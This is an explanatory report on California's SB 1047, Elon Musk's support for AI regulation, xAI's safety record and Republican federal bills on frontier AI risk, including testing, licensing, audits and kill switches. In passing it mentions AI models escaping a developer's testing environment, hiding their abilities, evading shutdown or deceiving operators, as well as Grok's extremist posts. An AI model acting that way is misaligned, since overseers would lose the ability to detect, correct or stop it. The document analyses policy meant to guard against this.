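The attorney general could sue over a violation and ask a court for damages or an order to stop. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just above the $100 million line, the maximum penalties were about $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only to violations from 2026 onward.

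### Democrats on both sides

Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who later wrote SB 53, also wrote SB 1047. His three coauthors in the state senate were Democrats too, according to his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. California lets outside groups formally sponsor bills, and SB 1047 had three such sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth-led group.

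Many of the bill's most prominent opponents were also Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" in a statement reproduced by Longterm Wiki. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* reports that Representatives Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna opposed it, as did San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to nine House Democrats, Encode Justice's Sunny Gandhi expressed surprise that members of a Congress "mired in gridlock" on AI would obstruct a state that was trying to act.

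The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, two days after Musk's post. The official count in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) is 48 to 16, although Ghaffary (2024) reported 41 to 9 that evening. The journal gives names without parties. Matching the names to the members' parties produces this breakdown:

| Assembly vote, August 28, 2024 | Yes | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
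| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |

The two Republicans who voted for the bill were Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron. Both were leaving the Assembly that year, so neither would have to defend the vote in another Assembly campaign. Musk's endorsement persuaded few Republican legislators, if any.

The state senate had passed an earlier version in May by 32 votes to 1. It approved the final text on August 29 by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. A party-line vote looks likely because Plural Policy lists nine Republicans in the chamber, the same as the number of no votes. But Wiener's office called the senate vote bipartisan, which would mean at least one Republican voted yes.

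Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected mainly that the bill regulated models by size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Fortune (2024) reported that he turned instead to a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed the bill and ran her own AI startup.

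Lofgren praised the veto and said she wanted Congress to write rules based on empirical data (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Wiener replied that companies' voluntary promises are unenforceable and seldom benefit the public (Office of Senator Scott Wiener). Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's milder SB 53 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

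The dispute over SB 1047 was only partly partisan. Democrats wrote the bill and cast nearly all the Assembly votes for it, while most of the Assembly Republicans who voted were against it. But a Democratic governor vetoed it, with the support of senior Democrats in Congress.

### Did Musk want regulation for 20 years?

Taken literally, Musk's claim means he was calling for AI regulation before August 2004, but his well-known public warnings began a decade later. In August 2014, after reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that October, he compared building AI to "summoning the demon" and said he was increasingly inclined to favor regulatory oversight, perhaps both national and international.

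Musk also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015 for AI safety research. That December he helped found OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit.

In July 2017 Musk told the National Governors Association, meeting in Rhode Island, that AI was "a fundamental existential risk" to civilization and a rare case in which government should regulate before a disaster instead of after one. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, said he was surprised to hear a call for regulation before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Musk answered that the government's first job was to learn about the technology, and that rules could follow. Many Republicans still make an objection close to Ducey's.

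By March 2023 Musk's position was less simple, because he was starting his own AI company. That month he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week before the letter appeared, so the pause would have held back the leading laboratory. Musk had incorporated xAI in Nevada two weeks before the letter. He announced the company that July and launched its first chatbot, Grok, in November.

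The public record supports only about half of the years Musk claims to have advocated AI regulation. Still, he has held this unfashionable view for ten years, since before he had a frontier AI company or a quarrel with OpenAI.

### Belief, rivalry or low cost

The simplest explanation is that Musk had long believed AI needed regulation. When he called for it in 2014 and 2017, he had little to gain, and Tesla could have lost because its driver-assistance software relies on AI. SB 1047 also addressed the dangers he had been describing, including a model that acts without human supervision.

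Musk was also linked to the bill's sponsors through Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and had advised xAI on safety since its launch. The center's sister organization sponsored SB 1047. Hendrycks may have urged Musk directly to support the bill, but he can't have been the source of Musk's worry about AI, which Musk voiced years before the center existed.

Rivalry with OpenAI is another serious explanation for Musk's support. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, fell out with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had sued the company twice by August 2024. OpenAI came out against SB 1047 only days before he endorsed it. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Anthropic gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). This put Musk's xAI and Anthropic, two younger companies trying to catch OpenAI, on one side and OpenAI,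 Google and Meta on the other. Commercial interest could explain that split, but so could concern about safety, since Musk and Anthropic's founders had worried about AI catastrophe for years.

If Musk's only aim was to hurt OpenAI, backing SB 1047 was a clumsy way to do it, because the bill would have bound xAI on the same terms. Hetzner judged that the law would probably affect Musk's company, which had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis. Unlike SB 53, the bill had no lighter set of duties for developers with smaller revenues. A young company with small sales and an expensive model would have faced the same requirements for audits, protocols and incident reports as Google.

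Complying with the bill might have cost xAI very little, though. The company had raised $6 billion that spring and could afford auditors. Wiener said the bill would write into law promises that the largest AI companies had already made, and xAI had made such promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The heavy fines would have applied only after real harm or an imminent threat. Musk also lost nothing by writing a single post, and the governor had not said he would sign the bill.

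These explanations are compatible, but they predict different behavior. If Musk acted from belief, xAI should take costly precautions that no law requires, and he should support rules even when OpenAI wants them too. If he acted from rivalry, his support should fade whenever a rule would hurt xAI more than its competitors. If he backed the bill because it would cost xAI little, he should back light rules and fight expensive ones. An internal xAI estimate of SB 1047's cost, written before August 26, would also help a great deal in telling these motives apart.

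In California, OpenAI is asking for a stronger SB 53, and the attorney general is backing a bill to slow AI development. Musk's response to these proposals would be a good test of why he supported SB 1047. If he endorsed rules that OpenAI, his main rival, also wanted, rivalry would explain very little of his support for regulation. Endorsing a bill that forced xAI to slow down would also weaken the explanation that he backed SB 1047 because it demanded little of him.

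### How xAI has behaved since

xAI's conduct is the weakest part of the case for Musk's sincerity. Under the Seoul commitments, companies were to publish a safety framework by February 2025. xAI published a draft that month and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

In July 2025 Grok posted praise of Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and released Grok 4 within days of the posts. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic customarily published safety reports for their models, though sometimes late, but xAI released Grok 4 without one. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the omission reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI, another competitor, called xAI's approach to safety "completely irresponsible". Hendrycks answered that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and in late August the company published a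 short report.

SB 1047 would have made that delay harder. It would have given a developer 30 days after release to send the attorney general a compliance statement, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, with an assessment of the critical harms the model might enable. Nothing required xAI to meet that deadline, and it published its report about six weeks after release, later than the bill Musk had endorsed would have allowed.

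The Future of Life Institute, which Musk had funded, gave xAI a D in its safety ratings in the summer of 2025. In January 2026, California's attorney general opened an investigation into sexualized images of women and children that people had made with Grok. The scandal suggested that xAI released products before adding safeguards, though it belongs with the harms to children that most Republicans have in mind and has little to do with catastrophe.

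xAI has accepted some AI regulations and opposed others. In July 2025 it agreed to sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers the most severe risks. It refused to sign the chapters on transparency and copyright, and said other parts of the EU's rules were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Meta refused the whole code, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed all of it. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law would expose trade secrets.

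This pattern is consistent with fearing catastrophe and disliking most other regulation, a coherent and fairly conservative position. It is also consistent with a company accepting whichever rules burden it least. The European chapter calls for frameworks and risk assessments of the kind xAI had already promised in Seoul, whereas the training-data law threatened something the company valued.

After SB 1047, Musk did less to defend state laws than his endorsement might have suggested. In the summer of 2025 he attacked the tax and spending package that for a time contained the moratorium, but his main complaint was its effect on the national debt. That October he gave a one-word endorsement of Sacks in the argument with Reid Hoffman over Anthropic. One word is weak evidence of his views, and Musk, who dislikes Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, may have been cheering an insult rather than the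 claim that SB 53 was a left-wing plot. Even so, he publicly sided with the official who was attacking state safety laws, a year after backing a bill stricter than SB 53.

In September 2026, the month of the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies, Musk supported slowing down AI development. He had taken the same position in 2023, when he signed a letter calling for a pause. His support deserves some credit, since a real slowdown would bind xAI too. But a company behind its rivals has less to lose from a slowdown than the leader does, and Musk built a competitor after signing the 2023 letter.

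Sincere belief seems to best explain Musk's support for AI regulation, because he voiced that support before the other motives existed. Rivalry and having little to lose may explain when he acts on his belief. It has had much less visible effect on how xAI releases its models, which is a good reason to want a law that doesn't depend on a founder's convictions.

### Can one man stand for conservatives?

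Musk is right of center in the sense that he backs Republican candidates, though he says he voted mostly for Democrats until 2022. He was the largest donor of the 2024 election, spending more than $250 million to help Trump and other Republicans, and then ran the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort. He broke with Trump over the tax bill in June 2025 and announced his own political party in July. By 2026 he was funding Republicans again.

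Musk came to fear AI when he was not a Republican, so his fear can't be evidence that conservative principles lead people to support frontier-risk rules. It is better evidence against the idea that only Democrats worry about AI, because he has kept it through every change of party.

Musk's giving also complicates the claim about money, because he was one of the field's earliest large donors and later spent the most to elect Trump. His $10 million is small next to what Moskovitz has given since, and it doesn't refute the figures that Sacks's allies cite. But it does mean that the field's early funding came from more than one side of politics.

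Musk meets some of the tests for a Republican advocate better than others. He held the view independently and endorsed a bill with duties and penalties. He does not appear to have suffered for it. The bill's opponents included the US Chamber of Commerce and Marc Andreessen, another of Trump's new supporters from the technology industry, but Trump chose Musk to help lead the cost-cutting effort less than three months after he posted his endorsement. Musk also has no constituents and has never had to vote on a bill. Only two of the 17 Republicans in the California Assembly voted for SB 1047.

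## What rules for catastrophic AI risk have Republicans in Congress proposed?

On April 16, 2024, four months before Musk endorsed SB 1047, Republican senators Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas proposed a stricter rule for the whole country. Their framework, published with the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King, would require a company to get a federal license before releasing a frontier model. Other Republicans in Congress have since proposed government testing, outside audits and mandatory shutdown switches. They disagree most about whether a federal official should be able to stop a release and whether states should keep their own rules.

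### A license to release

The four senators limited their framework to AI that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attack, and left aside other worries, such as lost jobs. The framework covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they were general-purpose or meant for work in fields such as bioengineering and cybersecurity.

Under the senators' proposal, companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power for AI would have had to vet their customers and report big purchases. A developer would have had to notify the government before training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four dangers and protect the model from theft. Before release, a federal body would have judged those safeguards and decided how widely the developer could share the model, for example by letting it publish the weights or limiting it to vetted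 customers. The senators suggested four options for the regulator: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, an interagency body or a new agency.

In December 2024 the group turned the framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later, and Romney retired.

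Critics who call AI safety a Democratic cause would find Moran harder to discount than Romney. Trump had endorsed Moran for reelection in 2022, whereas Romney voted to convict Trump in both of his impeachment trials. The two senators' reasoning was also conventional for Republicans, because they treated frontier AI as a weapons problem, to be handled much as the government handles other technology that terrorists or foreign adversaries could misuse.

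### Testing by the Energy Department

Next, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate on September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but has no revenue test. It covers anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a model for commercial use, so a startup that heavily retrained a large downloaded model could have the same duties as Google.

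Those developers would have to take part in an Energy Department testing program and give the department whatever it requested, including code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not release its model, even by publishing the weights for free. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit, whereas California can seek at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

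The department would have 90 days to set up the program. In classified tests, teams as skilled as real attackers would try to break a model's safeguards. The program would estimate how likely the model was to help an adversary make weapons, threaten critical infrastructure, escape human control or deceive the people running it, and the developer would receive a formal report. Within 360 days, and every year after that, the energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including possible licensing rules. The program would also draw up options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

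The bill requires developers to submit to testing, but it sets no safety criteria that a model must meet before release, and the department can't refuse a release because the results are bad. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) wrongly reported that a model could not reach consumers until it met such criteria. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) was more accurate. It concluded that the bill gave the department no formal power to regulate, but that compulsory disclosure backed by fines amounted to a "de facto regulatory scheme".

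The department might still be able to delay a model's release by insisting that its developer had not yet participated fully, because the bill doesn't define "participate" and sets no deadline for finishing a test. A court would probably have to decide whether the department could do this.

Sen. Josh Hawley's reasons for the bill went beyond catastrophic risk. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Hawley's office, described a program to track risks to national security, civil liberties and labor, and Hawley complained that the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported". The bill lists "significant erosion" of healthy labor markets alongside loss of control among the incidents to test for. It also defines loss of control very loosely, to include any system that behaves contrary to its programming or instructions,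 which would cover many ordinary software bugs. The bill is still a frontier-risk rule because it puts duties on developers of the largest models before release. But an energy secretary with little interest in catastrophic risk could devote much of the program to studying layoffs.

In March 2026, Blackburn released a draft of nearly 300 pages called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which combined catastrophic risk with other concerns. It would place a "duty of care" on AI developers, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026), and the populist site joebot.xyz's *The AMERICA Act* noted that it also dealt with bioweapons and loss of control. In her own case for the bill, *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Blackburn wrote that "first and foremost" it would protect children, and then mentioned artists, the costs of AI development to communities,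 and censorship.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, then spent months looking for a Democrat to sponsor a bill that would override them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reports that Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do to computer systems. On June 4, 2026, the two released a draft for public comment (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft names only those two as sponsors (US House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026), but the Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana also supported it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing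 the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The draft had 45 sections, many on subjects such as AI lessons in schools. Its frontier rules resembled SB 53, and Bullock found passages copied almost word for word. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks. A reprint on ArcaMax gave the penalty for violations as up to $1 million a day. The draft also added provisions that a state could not easily match, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal center that tests AI models, would get $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules, and would license private auditors.

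Bullock, who works on AI safety law, called this the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought Congress should not pass it as written, mainly because of its effect on state law. He also pointed out that if auditors found a company's safeguards inadequate, it was unclear whether the company would have to do anything about it.

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part as a separate bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, whereas SB 53 had two Democratic sponsors and no Republican ones. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, and divides these developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers in each higher tier also have the duties of the tiers below, according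 to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any amount | A public report on each new model by the time of release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A published safety framework; a yearly outside audit; registration; quarterly summaries of the risks from in-house use |
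| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks only whether a company has followed its own framework, while the licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. No state law discussed so far lets a federal agency decide who is qualified to make that judgment.

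Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects a model to produce $100 billion in benefits and sees a 1 percent chance that it will cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. Regulators in many industries weigh costs and benefits this way, but the test will not reassure people who fear human extinction, because a very dangerous model could pass if it were also very profitable.

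The tiers also miss companies that spend heavily but earn little, because the higher tiers require both high spending and high revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomed the spending test because it would catch such companies, and expected it to reveal more about Safe Superintelligence, the secretive company founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. But a company that spent $20 billion on a dangerous model and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, where the bill requires neither a safety framework nor an auditor. The Commerce Department could not fix this by itself, because the bill allows it to raise the thresholds but not to lower them.

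The reporting rules are stricter than those in SB 53. A developer must report a loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. The escape of OpenAI's models would probably have counted as a loss of control under these rules.

That escape seems to have influenced at least one Republican sponsor. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Houchin as saying that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week" and that such incidents shouldn't stay secret. Franklin liked that the bill would regulate a handful of companies and leave startups alone. Obernolte gave protection from catastrophic risk as one aim, alongside clear rules for developers and American leadership in AI. These are ordinary Republican arguments for limited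 regulation, and Obernolte had argued for clear rules and American leadership for years before he accepted any duties on developers.

### Bills about switching models off

On July 23, 2026, the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, Representatives Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican (not the Kansas senator Moran in the 2024 group), and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would amend the law that governs the Department of Homeland Security. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, developers of the most powerful AI systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the homeland security secretary could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

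An order could follow if a model hid its abilities, tried to avoid a shutdown, escaped control, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Most of the other proposals set the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion. Moran justified the bill in terms familiar to conservative Christians, saying that "stewardship" meant keeping the ability to control what people build (Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*).

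Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reported that the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a powerful model, and that a company that defied a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day. But the secretary's power applies to deployed models, so it would seem not to cover an escape during testing, like the OpenAI escape that had raised the alarm.

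John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed a simpler version in September. He said that under his AI Emergency Button Act, an advanced model sold in the United States "has got to have a kill switch", and that the company, not the government, would decide when to use it (The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). Kennedy described the fear of losing control more directly than most Republicans in Congress have. His worst case was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI keeps making itself more capable until people can no longer control it.

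Letting the company control the switch makes the bill easier for conservatives to accept but weakens it. A company whose model has gone wrong may hesitate to shut down its main product, especially if it isn't sure how serious the problem is. The switch also could not shut down copies that other people had downloaded, a limit it shares with SB 1047's shutdown rule.

Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who blocked Kennedy's bill, thought an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software. That is a fair objection to the word "advanced", but a computing threshold like the one in Hawley's bill would mostly resolve it. Paul also wanted Congress to hear from the industry first, and told reporters it would be "crazy" to "get on the floor one day and regulate an ..." (Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026)).

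The table compares the main proposals in order of date.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Duties before release | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework, April 2024 | Developers of certain models above 10^26 operations | Notice before training, safeguards and a license | A federal licensing body |
| Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a model above 10^26 operations | Federal testing, with code and weights on request | No one on the basis of a bad result, though a developer that refuses testing can't release |
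| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Mainly developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A safety framework and a report on the model | No official has a clear power |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | All developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | A public report, and for larger developers a safety framework and outside checks | The commerce secretary |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a powerful model | A working way to slow, suspend or shut down the model | The homeland security secretary, once the model is deployed |
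| AI Emergency Button Act, September 2026 | Companies selling advanced models in the United States | A shutdown switch | The company |

### A model that can help make a pathogen

Suppose a leading AI lab finishes training a model and finds, before release, that the model can guide someone with modest training through making a dangerous virus. Its help goes well beyond what is publicly available.

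Hawley's bill would require the laboratory to take part in the testing program and answer the Energy Department's requests, but not to volunteer the finding. The department's testers would probably find the same ability, since their job includes checking whether a model can help with weapons. They would describe it in a classified evaluation and recommend ways to contain it. The laboratory could disagree with the report and release the model anyway. The energy secretary could warn Congress, which would have to pass a new law to act, or another part of the government could step in under some other power. The laboratory would not face the $1 million daily fine, which is for refusing to be tested.

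The result would be different under the FRONTIER Act, which requires top-tier laboratories to publish how they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release or to use in-house, and to follow that policy. If a laboratory's policy rules out releasing a model, releasing it would break federal law and could cost the laboratory $1 million a day. A vague policy would give the laboratory more discretion.

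The discovery would not trigger the 72-hour deadline, because a dangerous ability counts as an incident only once someone steals the model, loses control of it or suffers harm. But the licensed verifier would have the right to see the laboratory's records and systems. If the new ability made the verifier's last favorable assessment out of date, the verifier would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department. If the verifier decided that the safeguards were inadequate and the danger was imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

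The secretary could then suspend the model's release, its use inside the company, or further work on it. An emergency order could take effect without warning and last up to 45 days. During that time the laboratory could demand a hearing, and the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

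Much would still depend on the secretary, who could issue an order but would not have to. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety, Bullock wrote in July. The department would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would have a year to hire a verifier once one was available. Until then, the secretary might learn of the virus problem only if the laboratory chose to mention it.

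A low-revenue laboratory with the same model would have no verifier. The secretary could still stop it, but might learn of the danger only from an employee or from the laboratory's public report on the day of release. The FRONTIER Act has no section protecting employees who speak up. The June draft had one, but it covered only those who reported a violation of federal law, and the laboratory in this example may not have broken any. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a separate bill from Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, would protect employees who warn the government of a "substantial and specific" danger, even if their company has obeyed the law. Bullock considers it the best model for whistleblower protection for that reason.

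### Government testers or private auditors

Hawley's bill gives the government the most information about a model but little power to act on it. The FRONTIER Act gives the commerce secretary the power to stop a model, though it lets officials see less for themselves. The Romney group wanted the government to have both extensive information about a model and the power to stop it.

There is a good argument for testing by the Energy Department. Its national laboratories design nuclear weapons and hold secrets that no AI company should have, so they can check for dangers that a company can't test for safely. The department also has no customers to please. But the government would collect the weights of the most powerful models from every developer, and a spy who got into that collection would do more damage than one who got into a single company.

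Obernolte's approach relies on private experts that the AI companies would choose and pay. Bullock warns about this arrangement in the Illinois law, which has no licensing system. Auditors there would compete to be the least troublesome, and little besides the chance of a lawsuit after a disaster would discourage a company from hiring a lenient one.

The FRONTIER Act deals with this by letting the Commerce Department license verifiers, set rules on their conflicts of interest and revoke their licenses if the models they approve turn out to be unsafe. But it protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Only people killed or seriously injured through a verifier's willful misconduct, or their families, would have a claim. The threat of losing a license would therefore be almost the only deterrent against approving unsafe models, and a department that doesn't care about AI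 safety is unlikely to revoke many licenses.

These choices fit the sponsors' attitudes to the industry. Hawley distrusts the companies and wants officials to see what happens inside them, while Obernolte wants the companies to know what the rules are. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would also protect them from the White House by making emergency orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might get around this by giving some other reason, but the bill is still notable because three House Republicans sponsored a limit on what a Republican president had just done. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department had used export controls to keep foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it.

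### What happens to state law

The same people split along similar lines over preemption. Hawley's bill does not address state law, so California, New York and Illinois would keep their frontier rules and the federal tests would apply in addition. This is consistent with his objection to the moratorium.

Obernolte has always wanted a national standard. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* lists avoiding a "patchwork of state regulations" among the FRONTIER Act's purposes. But he has changed how much federal regulation he offers in exchange for overriding state laws. Bullock says the moratorium would have replaced those laws with essentially nothing. The June draft included real federal duties but would have blocked for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

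Bullock thought courts would read that phrase broadly. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, which only the federal government could do. By the same logic, courts might strike down a state rule for chatbots if a company could obey it only by changing how it trained its model. The draft might therefore have blocked child-safety laws as well as SB 53.

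Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI, which backed the AI Kill Switch Act, opposed the draft for this reason. He praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

The FRONTIER Act largely meets these objections. It blocks state rules for AI developers only where they cover disclosure, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk, the three subjects on which it creates federal duties. It explicitly exempts laws that protect minors. Unlike the Cruz–Blackburn deal, it also replaces the state frontier rules it blocks with federal ones.

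However, the new preemption clause has no expiry date, while the one in the June draft would have ended after three years. The new clause also doesn't make clear whether it covers existing laws. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that SB 53's duties, which took effect in January 2026, aren't new. A developer would answer that the word "enforce" makes sense only if the clause covers existing laws. If the developer won, the clause would preempt most of SB 53.

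The clause might leave room for tougher state laws. A state could ban the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, as SB 1047 would have done, or require a shutdown switch, without regulating disclosure, audits or incident reports. Companies would surely challenge such laws, but the states seem to have a reasonable case based on the text alone.

States would also help enforce the rules. A state attorney general could ask to receive the federal incident reports and could sue a developer that broke the federal rules, but would have to pause the case if the US attorney general sued over the same violations. Under an administration hostile to the rules, a strong state case could therefore be held up by a weak federal one.

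Blackburn's position is between Hawley's and Obernolte's. She calls for one federal rulebook in the title of her article, but she has criticized Cruz and others for trying to limit state laws before a federal law exists. Most of the provisions she wants in that law concern children, artists and online platforms. A bill that satisfied her could override the states' frontier rules without replacing them with anything as strong, and a bill limited to catastrophic risk, like Obernolte's, would leave out the protections she cares about most.

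## How have Republicans acted when a bill needed their votes?

By early December 2026, no Republican in Congress had had to vote for or against a frontier-risk rule, because neither chamber had held a roll-call vote on one. The 99–1 vote on the moratorium protected state laws but put no duty on any developer, so it doesn't show whether Republicans would vote for such a rule. The remaining evidence is which bills Republicans sponsored, how they negotiated, when they objected, and how a Republican administration used its own powers.

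### Few sponsors and no votes

The table lists the Republicans who sponsored the main federal bills, and how far each bill got.

| Bill | Republican sponsors | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Romney, Jerry Moran | Lapsed within weeks |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Hawley, later Blackburn | Senate Commerce Committee |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin | Two House committees |
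| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Nathaniel Moran | Introduced in the House |
| AI Emergency Button Act, September 2026 | Kennedy | Blocked on the Senate floor by Rand Paul |

Seven of these nine Republicans sponsored bills in the Congress that ends in January 2027. They are three of the party's 53 senators and four of its roughly 220 House members, or less than 3 percent of Republicans in Congress. But the same bills had only five Democratic sponsors at introduction, so the short list doesn't show that Republicans were unusually reluctant. Three of the bills were also only a few months old when Congress left for the midterm elections.

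Hawley's bill has waited longest. Blackburn cosponsored it in March 2026, and Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that she might get it a hearing, because she chairs a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee, which has the bill. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows that none of the committee's 14 other Republicans had cosponsored it by June. Hawley isn't on that committee, but he is on the Judiciary Committee, which unanimously approved his GUARD Act. His seat there may partly explain why that bill has moved further, though child safety is also much easier for a senator to support.

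Ted Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, and his record gave supporters of frontier-risk rules little hope. In the summer of 2024, when Democrats ran the committee, it approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the government's AI Safety Institute into law. Three of the seven senators leading the bill were Republicans: Todd Young of Indiana, Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Blackburn, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. MeriTalk reported that Cruz called the institute "radical" and objected that the bill would make Biden's instructions permanent, but two years later he was negotiating a much stronger bill.

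### The summer's incidents

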